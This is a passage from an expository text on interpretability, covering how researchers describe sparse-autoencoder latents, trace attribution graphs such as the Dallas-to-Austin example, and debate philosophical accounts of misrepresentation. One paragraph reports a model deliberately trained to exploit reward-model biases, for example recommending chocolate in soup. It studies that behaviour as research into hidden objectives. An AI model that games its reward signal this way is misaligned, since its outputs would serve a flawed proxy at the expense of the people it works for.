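If a latent's inputs and effects differ, a full description covers both and ideally explains how they are related. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that writes such descriptions. A language model proposes what makes the latent fire, what the latent promotes, and how the two are connected. It then tests these proposals with tools that record activations and steer the latent, and revises whatever fails, for up to ten rounds. By default, DAFI steers at the token where the latent is most active, so it studies effects in contexts where the latent normally fires.

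DAFI's input score is higher when a description's examples make the latent fire and its near misses don't. Its output score is the share of the total rise in logits that the description accounts for, minus a penalty if the description also covers tokens whose logits fell. On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for token change.

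The second gap is partly because DAFI receives its scores after every round and keeps its best attempt, while token change gets one attempt and no feedback. DAFI also processes about 758,000 tokens of text per latent, over 150 times as many as token change. Both output scores depend on a language model's judgement, although a second model agreed with 87% of its pass-or-fail decisions on output descriptions.

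Liu and colleagues then compared the meanings at both ends of 215 latents that had good descriptions of each. Only 29.3% had the same meaning at both ends, such as a latent that fires on building materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". Another 63.7% had different but related meanings. For example, a latent that fires on text about tourism promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. The researchers found no connection in the remaining 7%, which included a latent that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These shares depend on how broadly one defines "the same", but they fit the earlier finding that fewer than half of the latents had similar descriptions at both ends.

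Knowing both what activates a latent and what it changes in the output also helped in choosing latents for steering. On 500 AxBench concepts, selection based on DAFI's descriptions scored 23.2% higher than no selection, averaged over different cut-offs, and 30.5% higher than selection by the output score of Arad and colleagues. This implies that selecting by output score did slightly worse here than not selecting. The test used a smaller model than the one on which Arad and colleagues reported their gains, so their method may not transfer between models.

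The least certain part of DAFI's descriptions is the link between what a latent fires on and what it promotes. One latent fires on currencies and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", and the agent explains that currencies evoke the countries that use them. Two researchers who rated 40 such explanations mostly agreed with the automatic scores. But people and language models can find a sensible link between many pairs of topics, so a sensible explanation doesn't establish the mechanism. The latent might promote these words directly, or it might activate other latents that do. To find out which, a researcher has to trace its effect through the layers between it and the output.

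## Tracing which later parts of the network use a unit

Suppose a language model has a unit *t* that is 1 when the prompt is about Texas and 0 otherwise. On a prompt that asks for the capital of Texas, removing *t* lowers the logit of "Austin" by 2. The answer clearly depends on the unit, but the model could be using it in several ways. The unit might add 2 to the logit directly. It might instead switch on a later unit *b*, which fires only if the prompt is about Texas and also asks for a capital. Then *b* = ReLU(*t* + *c* − 1), where *c* is 1 for prompts that ask for a capital and 0 for others. Or each route might do half the work:

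| Logit of "Austin" | Drop on removing *t* | Drop on removing *t* with *b* held at its normal value | Drop on removing *t* when nobody asks for a capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*t* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2*b* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *t* + *b* | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating or steering *t* on the original prompt gives the same result in all three networks, but they behave differently on other prompts. If the logit is 2*t*, any mention of Texas makes "Austin" more likely, even in a text about barbecue. If it is 2*b*, that happens only when the prompt asks for a capital. Holding *b* at its normal value while changing *t* distinguishes the networks by blocking the route through *b*, but the researcher first has to find *b* among the many candidates in a real model.

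### What drives a unit and what it drives

A unit's *receptive field* is whatever in the input drives it, and its *projective field* is whatever it drives later in the network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) takes these terms from the neuroscientists Lehky and Sejnowski, who in 1988 trained a network to judge the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Some of its units had receptive fields like those of visual cortex cells that many researchers took for edge and bar detectors, although the network's task was to judge curvature.

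A unit's effect on the output can be the opposite of what its receptive field suggests. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that fires when "Austin" is likely to be the next word and makes the model less likely to write it. Someone who knew only the latent's receptive field would expect strengthening it to make the model more likely to write "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often see latents like this in late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

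Both fields can also change from one input to the next. Melander and colleagues studied a small network that predicts how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. The pattern of light that drove a cell varied from moment to moment, depending on which groups of earlier units were active. It was sometimes a spot with a contrasting surround and sometimes an oriented or textured pattern. A researcher can therefore use the weights to describe a unit's connections in general, or measure its role on particular inputs.

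### Reading a latent's connections from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, take the general approach to SAE latents. Their method uses no text at all. It multiplies a latent's own weights by four of the model's weight matrices:

| Question | Weights of the latent | Weights of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens switch it on? | Those that decide when it fires | Embeddings, the vectors for the input tokens |
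| Which tokens does it promote? | The direction it writes | The matrix that produces the logits |
| What does it make later attention heads look for? | The direction it writes | Query weights of each head in the next layer |
| What makes later attention heads look at it? | The direction it writes | Key weights of each head in the next layer |

The calculation for promoted tokens is the vocabulary projection described earlier. The two for attention need some explanation. An attention head is the part of a language model that moves information from one token position to another. At each position it computes a list of numbers called a *query*, and compares it with another list, called a *key*, from every position up to that one. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from the key's position. Liu and Deng calculate this match for every pair of latents:

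*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

Here *q*ᵢ is the query that latent *i* would produce alone, *k*ⱼ is the key that latent *j* would produce alone, and *d* is the length of these lists. The softmax function then turns the scores for one query into shares of attention that add up to 1.

### How many latents the weights account for

Liu and Deng set three conditions for saying that a latent has a clear meaning in terms of tokens. Its top ten tokens must be spelled alike, as "http" and "HTTPS" are. The model must represent them by similar vectors. And the latent must favour a few tokens strongly instead of spreading its effect over a hundred. For attention, they call a latent a *query specialist* if it would give more than 95% of some head's attention to only ten latents, and a *key hub* if its ten keenest queries would each give it more than 25% on average. These are the percentages of latents that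 qualify, averaged over layers:

| Model | Clear input tokens | Clear output tokens | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.2 | 25.6 | 53.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9 | 20.8 | 9.8 | 0.9 |

Liu and Deng conclude that about a quarter of latents directly predict output tokens, but that figure depends heavily on their cut-offs. They set each cut-off at the median for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's latents meet any one condition by construction. Moving the cut-offs to the 25th percentile raises the share to about 50% in both Gemma models, and moving them to the 75th lowers it to about 10%.

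The spelling condition also excludes many latents whose output is easy to understand. The latent from the previous section that promotes "mortar" and "limestone" would probably fail it, because related words are often spelled differently. The other three quarters therefore include latents that have a clear effect on the output.

The pattern across layers is more robust, keeping roughly the same shape when the cut-offs change moderately. In the Gemma models, latents with clear output tokens are common in early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. In Llama there are almost none in the first layers, and the share climbs to over 60% in the last. Llama's early latents do have clear *input* tokens. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma's use of one matrix both to read tokens in and to produce logits, while Llama uses two separate matrices. In Gemma, a latent that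 recognises a token will therefore also appear to promote it.

To check these predictions, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 latents with clear output tokens in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama. They paired each latent with a control that failed all three conditions but fired at the same place in the same text and wrote a direction of nearly the same length. Removing the selected latent typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for the control. The selected latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

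The comparison is less fair than it looks, because an ablation removes the direction multiplied by the latent's activation, and Liu and Deng matched only the directions. They tested each selected latent on the text that activates it most, while its partner only had to be active there, so some of the gap may reflect stronger activation. They also measured the effect on the token that the selected latent promotes most, though the gap was even wider when they measured the change in the probabilities of all tokens.

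The same kind of test supports the predictions about attention. In at least 93% of pairs, removing the query specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than removing its partner did. Removing a key hub typically changed the attention from later positions to the hub's position by less than 0.3 percentage points, but this was still 9 to 37 times the change from removing its partner.

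### Where weights alone mislead

A language model rescales its activations before each attention layer and before producing the logits. It rescales the sum of everything active at a position, while Liu and Deng rescale each latent separately. They found that leaving out the rescaling hardly changes how latents rank on the attention scores. But both versions treat each latent in isolation, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate when many latents are active.

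The ablations also don't test the predictions about input tokens, as Liu and Deng acknowledge. Removing a latent removes its output but can't show what activated it. Researchers can test these predictions by feeding the model text that contains the predicted tokens and recording whether the latent activates.

Another problem arises when an SAE divides one role among several latents. Suppose a latent scores 8 with one key and 0 with 99 others, so that the key gets 97% of the attention. If the SAE instead learns two latents of equal length at right angles that add up to the same direction, each scores about 5.7 with that key after rescaling and gives it 74%. Neither counts as a query specialist, although they have the same effect together. Liu and Deng illustrate the problem with two scaled-down copies of one direction, but their rescaling would restore those to full size. Such splitting may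 be one reason Llama, whose SAEs have twice as many latents as Gemma's, has so few specialists.

Two further choices could lower the counts in any model. The calculation makes each latent compete for attention with every other latent in the SAE, though only a few hundred might be active at once in real text. It also considers only the attention heads in the very next layer, so it misses latents that have their effect in later layers. All four calculations also leave out the *MLP layers*, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention and make up a large part of the model.

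Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see connections that don't matter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that weights between latents were often harder to interpret than connections measured on a particular prompt, because of interference. When directions overlap, two latents can have a sizeable weight between them even if they never fire on the same text. A list of weights therefore includes connections that the model never uses.

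### What each neuron contributes to an answer

Melander and colleagues start instead from actual inputs. Their method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), calculates how much each hidden neuron contributes to one chosen number. For an image classifier, this number is usually the logit of the class the network ranks highest for the picture.

The simplest estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient, but in the earlier example where the output is *x*²/4, that was twice the true effect. *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along a path from a starting point, such as zero, to the actual value, then multiplies that average by the change in activation. Here, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, and 2 × ½ gives the true effect, 1. When a layer has many neurons, their contributions add up to the change in the output between the starting point and the actual input.

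The researchers did this for layers of ResNet-50, using 10 steps along the path and 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. They call the copies of one unit at all positions in a picture a *channel*. Adding up the copies' contributions gives one number per channel for each picture.

They then trained an SAE on these contributions instead of activations. It learned groups of channels, which they call *modes*, that tend to contribute together. A mode is a list of weights, one per channel, and a picture's contributions are approximately a sum of a few modes. The SAE had three times as many modes as channels, and the sums explained about 85% of the variance on average.

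Contributions differed from activations in several ways:

- **Fewer channels counted.** In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the concentration grew towards the output. Many channels were active on a picture without doing much for the answer.
- **Some active channels worked against the answer.** An activation after a ReLU is never negative, but a contribution can be. In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly in favour of the answer at some positions also tended to contribute strongly against it at others. In later layers, the two were much less related.
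- **Modes matched classes better.** In the middle layers especially, modes learned from contributions correlated more strongly with particular classes, such as pandas, than modes learned from activations did.

The match with classes is partly built into the method, even though, as Melander and colleagues point out, the SAE never received class labels. Each contribution is to the logit of the class the network predicted, so calculating it already uses the network's output. An activation in a middle layer reflects only the network's computation up to that layer, so we should expect contributions to match classes better than activations do.

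Ablation is a stronger test because it measures accuracy rather than correlation. Melander and colleagues removed 2% of the channels in one layer, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow". Accuracy on black widow spiders fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. When they kept only the channels picked out by such modes, the network could still recognise the target class but little else. Across ImageNet's classes, they could stop the network from recognising a class by removing fewer channels when they chose the channels by contributions rather than by activations.

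The modes can also show which parts of a picture matter when the researchers trace the gradient from the output back to the pixels through only the channels in one mode. Two modes that matched the class "violin" responded to things like shiny wood and hands, even in pictures of other classes. "Violin mode" would therefore be a poor name for either, just as "youth hostel unit" would be a poor name for the bed unit.

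In vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, CODEC's contributions still worked better than activations for choosing what to remove, but the ablations were less effective than in ResNet-50. CODEC's modes also cover only channels whose total contribution is positive, so they leave out those that mainly lower the answer's logit. And CODEC doesn't trace how one unit affects another. It could show that a Texas unit and a later Austin unit both raise a logit, but not that the first acts through the second.

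### Turning one prompt into a graph

MLP layers make it difficult to trace how the units of a language model connect. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE latent typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Tracing a latent through an MLP layer therefore means tracing all of those neurons.

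They solve this by replacing the MLP layer with a *transcoder*. Like an SAE, a transcoder has latents, few of which are active at once, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Ameisen and colleagues use a version in which each latent takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents.

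The researchers then run one prompt through the original model and fix two things at the values they had on that prompt: how much attention each position pays to every other, and the amount of rescaling. With these fixed, each latent's direct effect on the input of a later latent is simply proportional to its activation. They can now draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the likeliest next tokens and *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

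*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w*ₛₜ is the combined strength of all direct connections from what the source writes to what the target reads. The edges into a latent add up to its total input, and the latent fires if this total is above its threshold.

Suppose (with made-up numbers) that a latent for saying "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas latent, 2 from a latent for saying a capital, 0.5 from a Dallas latent and 0.5 from an error node, for a total input of 6. If its threshold is 4, removing the Texas latent leaves an input of 3, and the Austin latent no longer activates, even though the Texas edge made up only half of the input. An edge is therefore an exact share of the input on that prompt, but only a prediction of what will happen if someone changes the source.

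Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes remain, so researchers label them by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with similar meanings and roles. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar procedure to a model that takes pictures as well as text.

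### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training text.

In the graph, latents for Dallas raise latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" raise a group that promotes the names of capitals, which the researchers label "say a capital". Both this group and the Texas group raise the output "Austin", directly and through a "say Austin" group. Other edges run straight from Dallas to Austin.

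The researchers tested the graph by setting each group's activation in the original model to a negative multiple of its usual value. Inhibiting the Dallas group lowered the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group lowered "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that aren't capitals.

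The most informative test replaced the middle step. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of latents for California in the corresponding part of the graph. They then inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group on the original Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some of these needed a stronger intervention.

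A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain "Sacramento", so the swap is good evidence that later layers can take whichever state is represented and find its capital. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas rather than through the direct edges from Dallas. If the two routes are redundant, removing either one could leave the answer unchanged. The negative activations also lie outside the latents' natural range, so the objection to strong steering applies too.

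Some of the agreement between graph and experiment was guaranteed. To intervene on latents that write to several layers, the researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer. Any direct effect they measure before that layer has to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which this procedure doesn't determine. They also chose their labels and groups before seeing the intervention results, which makes the successes harder to dismiss.

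The graph also helps show which parts of a latent's label are relevant to a given prompt. One of the Texas latents usually fires on text about law and government in Texas. That description is accurate, but only the state matters in this prompt. The legal part might matter a lot in a question about Texan courts.

Another example from Lindsey and colleagues shows how an intervention could mislead someone who hadn't traced the routes. They studied a version of the model trained, like the altered Haiku described earlier, to exploit biases in reward models, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the latents for reward-model biases had only a weak influence on this answer. Stronger routes ran from latents for ordinary cooking, such as one for herbs, so the training had apparently also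 tied chocolate to recipes in general. Yet steering against the bias latents changed the answer to "vegetables", which on its own would suggest that they were the main cause. The two results are compatible, because a weak influence can decide between two answers that are almost equally likely, and strong steering exaggerates that influence.

### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, and the original may work differently. When the transcoder's latents replace the MLP layers with no correction for errors, the substitute's most likely next token often differs from the original's. The best version that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on 50% of the test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on easy text.

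When building a graph, the researchers add the errors back in, so the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly. This match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way, because adding the errors would produce it for any transcoder, however bad. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, since the errors are specific to that input. The researchers use the interventions to test whether the two models also respond alike to a change inside them.

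The error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace what caused them. In the best of the four kinds of transcoder that *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares, about 90% of the influence arriving at a typical node came from something other than errors, but only about 62% of the influence running from the prompt to the answer avoided error nodes the whole way. The second figure is lower because errors accumulate along a route. If 90% of the influence avoids error nodes at each step, only 59% avoids them over five steps.

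Attention is a larger gap. The graphs show information moving between positions but not why the model moved it, because the researchers fixed the attention at the start. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" seems to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. Liu and Deng's query and key calculations address this part of the computation, but for latents in general rather than for a particular prompt.

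The interpretation of a graph also depends on who reads it, because grouping the latents takes a lot of work and judgement. Someone who expects a two-step argument may find groups that fit one. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model do the labelling and grouping instead, and tests this on graphs that include questions about capitals. The results are useful, according to the paper, but the method ignores the edges between latents and where in the model and the prompt each latent is active. It could therefore merge two groups that have the same meaning but different roles.

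Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. The Dallas graph shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer a question in two internal steps, but not how often it does so. Because the method misses so much, a mechanism's absence from a graph is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

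## Deciding what a unit is for when it fires on the wrong input

Suppose an image classifier has a unit that fires on horses, and later layers use it to label images "horse". The unit also fires on a photograph of a cow at night, and the classifier labels that "horse" too. Most people would say the unit made a mistake, but perhaps it represents "horse or cow at night", in which case it fired correctly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made examples like this famous. Philosophers call the difficulty the *disjunction problem*, because the rival label joins two things with "or".

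### An error or a second meaning

A theory on which a state represents whatever causes it cannot account for error, because anything that should count as a mistake becomes part of what the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Because a small fox can cause the belief, on such a theory the belief is about "a cat or a small fox", so Joan has made no mistake.

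Scores based on recordings have the same weakness. Suppose the unit fires on 900 of 1,000 horses, on 90 of 100 cows at night and on nothing else. The intersection over union is 900 / 1,090, or 0.83, for "horse" and 990 / 1,100, or 0.90, for "horse or cow at night". A researcher who picks the higher-scoring label will choose the second. The same will happen with any group of inputs on which the unit wrongly fires nearly every time.

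A unit with one function that makes errors can look just like a polysemantic unit. It helps to check whether the rest of the network also confuses the two kinds of input. A classifier with a neuron for cat faces and car fronts can still distinguish cats from cars, because other neurons respond differently to them. The classifier in the example does mislabel the cow as a horse, which at least suggests an error somewhere.

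The distinction matters to anyone repairing the classifier. If the unit is a faulty horse detector, the layers before it need to get better at recognising animals in the dark. If it correctly detects both horses and dark cows, the layers after it need another signal to separate the two. The distinction also matters to anyone monitoring a chatbot with a latent called "deception" that fires on novels, because they have to decide whether to treat those firings as false alarms.

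Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in the brain. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If the brain's face area responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces, recordings would support the label "face or outlet". The response to outlets counts as an error only if we assume the area has some task, such as identifying other people.

### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted conditions for representation into tests for language models:

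| Criterion | What the researcher changes | Effect on probes for the property | Effect on the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | Nothing | A probe predicts the property on new inputs | None |
| Use: the model uses this information for its task | Makes the property harder to read | Every suitable probe becomes less certain | The output gets worse in a way that fits the property |
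| Misrepresentation: an activation can be wrong about the property | Corrects the property on an input where the model fails | Every suitable probe moves towards the true answer | The output improves in a way that fits the property |

Nobody can directly observe how later layers interpret an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The probes must be accurate and meet constraints such as being linear and no larger than necessary. Both interventions must leave the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Researchers can't check every other property, so Harding suggests checking the ones that appear in plausible explanations and comparing the interventions' side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

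Requiring the effect to fit the property rules out some misleading results. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its predictions might be worse, but the change would have nothing to do with grammatical number.

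Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an invented explanation for an error by BERT. After being trained to judge grammar, BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test this by changing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

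*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a simpler test of misrepresentation. The researcher copies activations from an input that has the property into a run on one that doesn't, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to mistake the second input for one with the property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a similar experiment on Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes can read the state of each square from the model's activations. When researchers edited a square's state in the activations, the model's predictions changed and included moves that were illegal on the real board.

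This kind of test is easier to pass because the researcher creates the error. It shows that those activations can mislead the later layers. Harding's test checks whether the activations caused an error the model made on its own, which is the question about the cow.

But Harding's test doesn't determine which of the two labels is right for the horse unit. If the property is "horse", the unit should not have fired for the cow. Correcting its activation should make the classifier less likely to answer "horse", so the unit misrepresented the cow. If the property is "horse or cow at night", the activation was correct, and the later layers made the mistake by treating it as if it meant "horse". Baker and colleagues call this kind of error "misuse".

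What a unit is for also depends on the task. Firing on the cow produces the wrong output in a classifier that names animals, but the right action in a self-driving car that uses the same unit to brake for large animals. Harding specifies the task in advance and accepts that what a unit represents is then relative to that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls this reasonable for her purposes but best avoided in a general theory.

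Some philosophers also leave out the third criterion, the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* argues that a test for representation needn't include it, because representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its own purposes. That may be right for deciding whether a unit represents anything, but calling the firing on the cow a mistake still requires a standard for what counts as one.

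### What training shaped the unit to do

One such standard comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Ancestors whose hearts pumped blood survived and reproduced, so pumping is the heart's function, even when a heart has stopped. The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others use this idea to explain misrepresentation. On their view, a state can have the function of representing horses and fail to perform it, just as a heart can fail to pump.

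In a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection. Suppose the horse unit's firing lowered the loss on 500 training photographs of horses and raised it on one photograph of a dark cow. Training kept the unit's weights because firing on horses lowered the loss, so the unit's function is to detect horses. Firing on the cow is an error, even though training never eliminated it.

The comparison with a failing heart is imperfect because a heart may stop from damage, whereas the unit computes exactly what its weights determine when it fires on the cow. Here "malfunction" can only mean failing to do what training shaped the unit to do. Harding notes that some philosophers who accept functions of this kind don't count errors caused by poor conditions, such as darkness, as misrepresentation.

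An SAE's training shapes each latent to help reconstruct activations, which doesn't establish what the original network's training shaped that direction to do. The "Stark" latent came from a network with random weights, so on this view it had no function in that network, although its description was accurate.

### Whether training shapes single units

Training minimises a loss that depends on the whole network's output. A classifier could be perfectly accurate with a unit that fires on horses, dark cows and submarines, as long as other units let later layers tell the three apart. So it may seem wrong to say that training selected any one unit for a job.

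The same objection would apply to hearts, since whole animals survive or die. Biologists disagree about what natural selection acts on, and *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) mentions the "gene's eye view", on which it acts only on genes. But a unit can have a function because of what it contributes to the network, just as a heart can because of what it contributes to the animal.

Training by gradients is also more specific than natural selection, because it calculates a separate adjustment for every weight. If *w* is a weight leading into a unit with activation *a*, the effect of *w* on the loss *L*ᵢ for example *i* is

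∂*L*ᵢ/∂*w* = (∂*L*ᵢ/∂*a*) (∂*a*/∂*w*)

The first factor shows whether a higher activation would raise or lower the loss on that example, and the second measures how the weight affects the activation. A researcher with the training data could use these values to estimate which examples shaped the unit. The values depend on what the other units were computing at the time, so they describe the unit's contribution to one particular network.

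Appealing to a unit's training history is a good answer to the claim that training acts only on the whole, but it won't always favour a simple label. In the example from Bricken and colleagues, a neuron lowered the loss more by firing for two features, A and B, than for A alone, so its history supports the label "A or B". Training history can therefore distinguish a unit with two meanings from one that makes errors.

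### Inputs that training never separated

Suppose the training photographs contained no dark cows. A unit that fires on horses and a unit that fires on horses or dark cows would then have had the same effect on the loss, so it is unclear which one training selected. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a similar complaint by Fodor about biology. If flies are the only small, dark flying things in an animal's surroundings, natural selection seems unable to favor a detector of flies over a detector of small, dark flying things. A frog, for example, may detect flies or just black dots.

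One reply is to ask which property explains why firing helped. A black dot feeds a frog only if the dot is a fly. In a classifier trained on labelled pictures, firing lowered the loss because the pictures had the label "horse". This favours "horse" over "horse-shaped outline", but it makes the unit's function depend on the labels people gave the pictures. If they had mistakenly labelled 50 dark cows "horse", firing on those cows would have lowered the loss too. A language model learns to predict text without such labels, so it is harder to say which property explains the lower loss.

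A function can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and its makers began to optimise it for play. Language models are usually trained in several stages with different objectives, and a later stage may give an existing unit a new function. Harding adds that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt can also do this, since it changes no weights.

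Some biologists and philosophers judge what a trait is for only by recent selection, so a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. For a network, this would mean asking which of the unit's effects still lowered the loss late in training. Many training methods include *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. A unit that keeps large weights despite this is probably still useful, though perhaps not for what first shaped it.

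In a more radical objection, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This "Swampman" has no history of evolution or learning, so on Millikan's kind of theory his states have no functions and represent nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that this was the main reason for not adopting the theory in an informal survey of its author's colleagues.

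If a unit's function depends on its training history, two networks with identical weights but different histories would have units with different functions, even though they gave the same output on every input. It would be odd to prefer one of them as a product for that reason. Someone who downloads a model without its training data can therefore learn everything about how it will behave and still not know what its units are for in this sense.

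### Alternatives to training history

A researcher can look at what later layers predict when the unit fires, instead of looking back at training. Suppose a language model's "horse" latent fires during a story about a cow in the dark. If the latent makes "neighed" and "saddle" more likely, the model is treating the cow as a horse, and its predictions will be wrong when the farmer starts milking. If the latent makes "neighed" and "mooed" equally likely, "horse or cow" is a better label. Researchers can measure these effects by ablating the latent and recording the logits. The method is less useful when the response would be the same under either label, as with a frog that snaps at both flies and black dots.

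A unit's function could also depend on future selection. The response to the cow would be an error if further training with correct labels removed it. This account covers inputs absent from the original data, and unlike an evolutionary biologist, a researcher can copy the network and run the experiment. But the result depends on the data the researcher chooses. If the copy were trained to give horses and cows the same label, it might keep the response. It is also strange to call a firing a mistake today because of training that may never happen.

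Fodor's own answer is *asymmetric dependency*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987. A dark cow triggers the thought "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would trigger it even if dark cows didn't. To test for this in a network, one could try removing each response by further training. If removing the response to horses also removes the response to dark cows, but not the other way round, the cow response is secondary. If a neuron responds independently to cat faces and car fronts, either response should survive without the other. The test can't easily distinguish "horse" from "horse-shaped outline", though, because horses themselves may trigger the unit only through their outline.

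Another option is to label the unit "looks like a horse". The cow did look like a horse in the dark, so under this label the unit fired correctly and only the classifier's final answer was wrong. This label is often sensible for a unit in an early layer, which responds only to the picture's appearance. But it needs a standard for what looks like a horse that doesn't depend on whether the unit fires. Otherwise the label can never be wrong and can't be used to predict how the unit will respond to new pictures.

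Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need any of these distinctions. If they know which inputs make the unit fire and what it does to the output, calling some firings errors adds nothing to their predictions. The philosopher Robert Cummins defends a related idea, that a part's function is what it contributes to some activity of the whole system. Critics object that on this view a part can't malfunction, because a part that can't make a contribution doesn't have that function. Some defenders reply that biology doesn't need the concept of malfunction, or that a malfunction is just statistically unusual behaviour.

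This approach works well for inputs that researchers have already tested. But nobody can test a chatbot on every input, and a label such as "horse" is useful partly because it helps researchers predict how the unit will respond to new ones. Someone repairing a network also needs some idea of what it should have done.

### When no amount of neural data is enough

Pressing on a closed eye makes people see light. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, take this as evidence that pressure activates the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. If so, the hypothesis that these cells represent both light and touch fits recordings better than the hypothesis that they represent only light, but neuroscientists consider the idea that they represent touch absurd. Similarly, alcohol affects the organ of balance, but nobody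 thinks that this organ represents how much a person has drunk.

A neuron that fires on both snakes and garden hoses might represent snakes, which would make its response to hoses an error, or it might represent long, rope-like shapes, in which case neither response is an error. More experiments wouldn't help, because each would confirm that the neuron responds to both. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neural data alone can decide between two hypotheses about representation. Scientists can accept all the same recordings and still disagree, because each can dismiss the responses that don't fit their hypothesis as errors.

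Behaviour may not settle what a unit is for either. In one thought experiment, a sea creature has receptors that respond to both light and touch, and it moves towards whatever activates them. Its behaviour fits two descriptions of what the receptors detect, "light" and "light or touch". If its ancestors found more food in well-lit places, and moving towards touch brought no similar benefit, that would be a reason to call the receptors light detectors.

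Counting how often each cause occurs is not a reliable substitute for history, because a detector can be useful even if most of its firings are errors. Baker and colleagues point out that fleeing from a harmless animal is a much less serious mistake than failing to flee from a predator. Counting could still classify pressure on the retina as the exception, since light activates the retina far more often.

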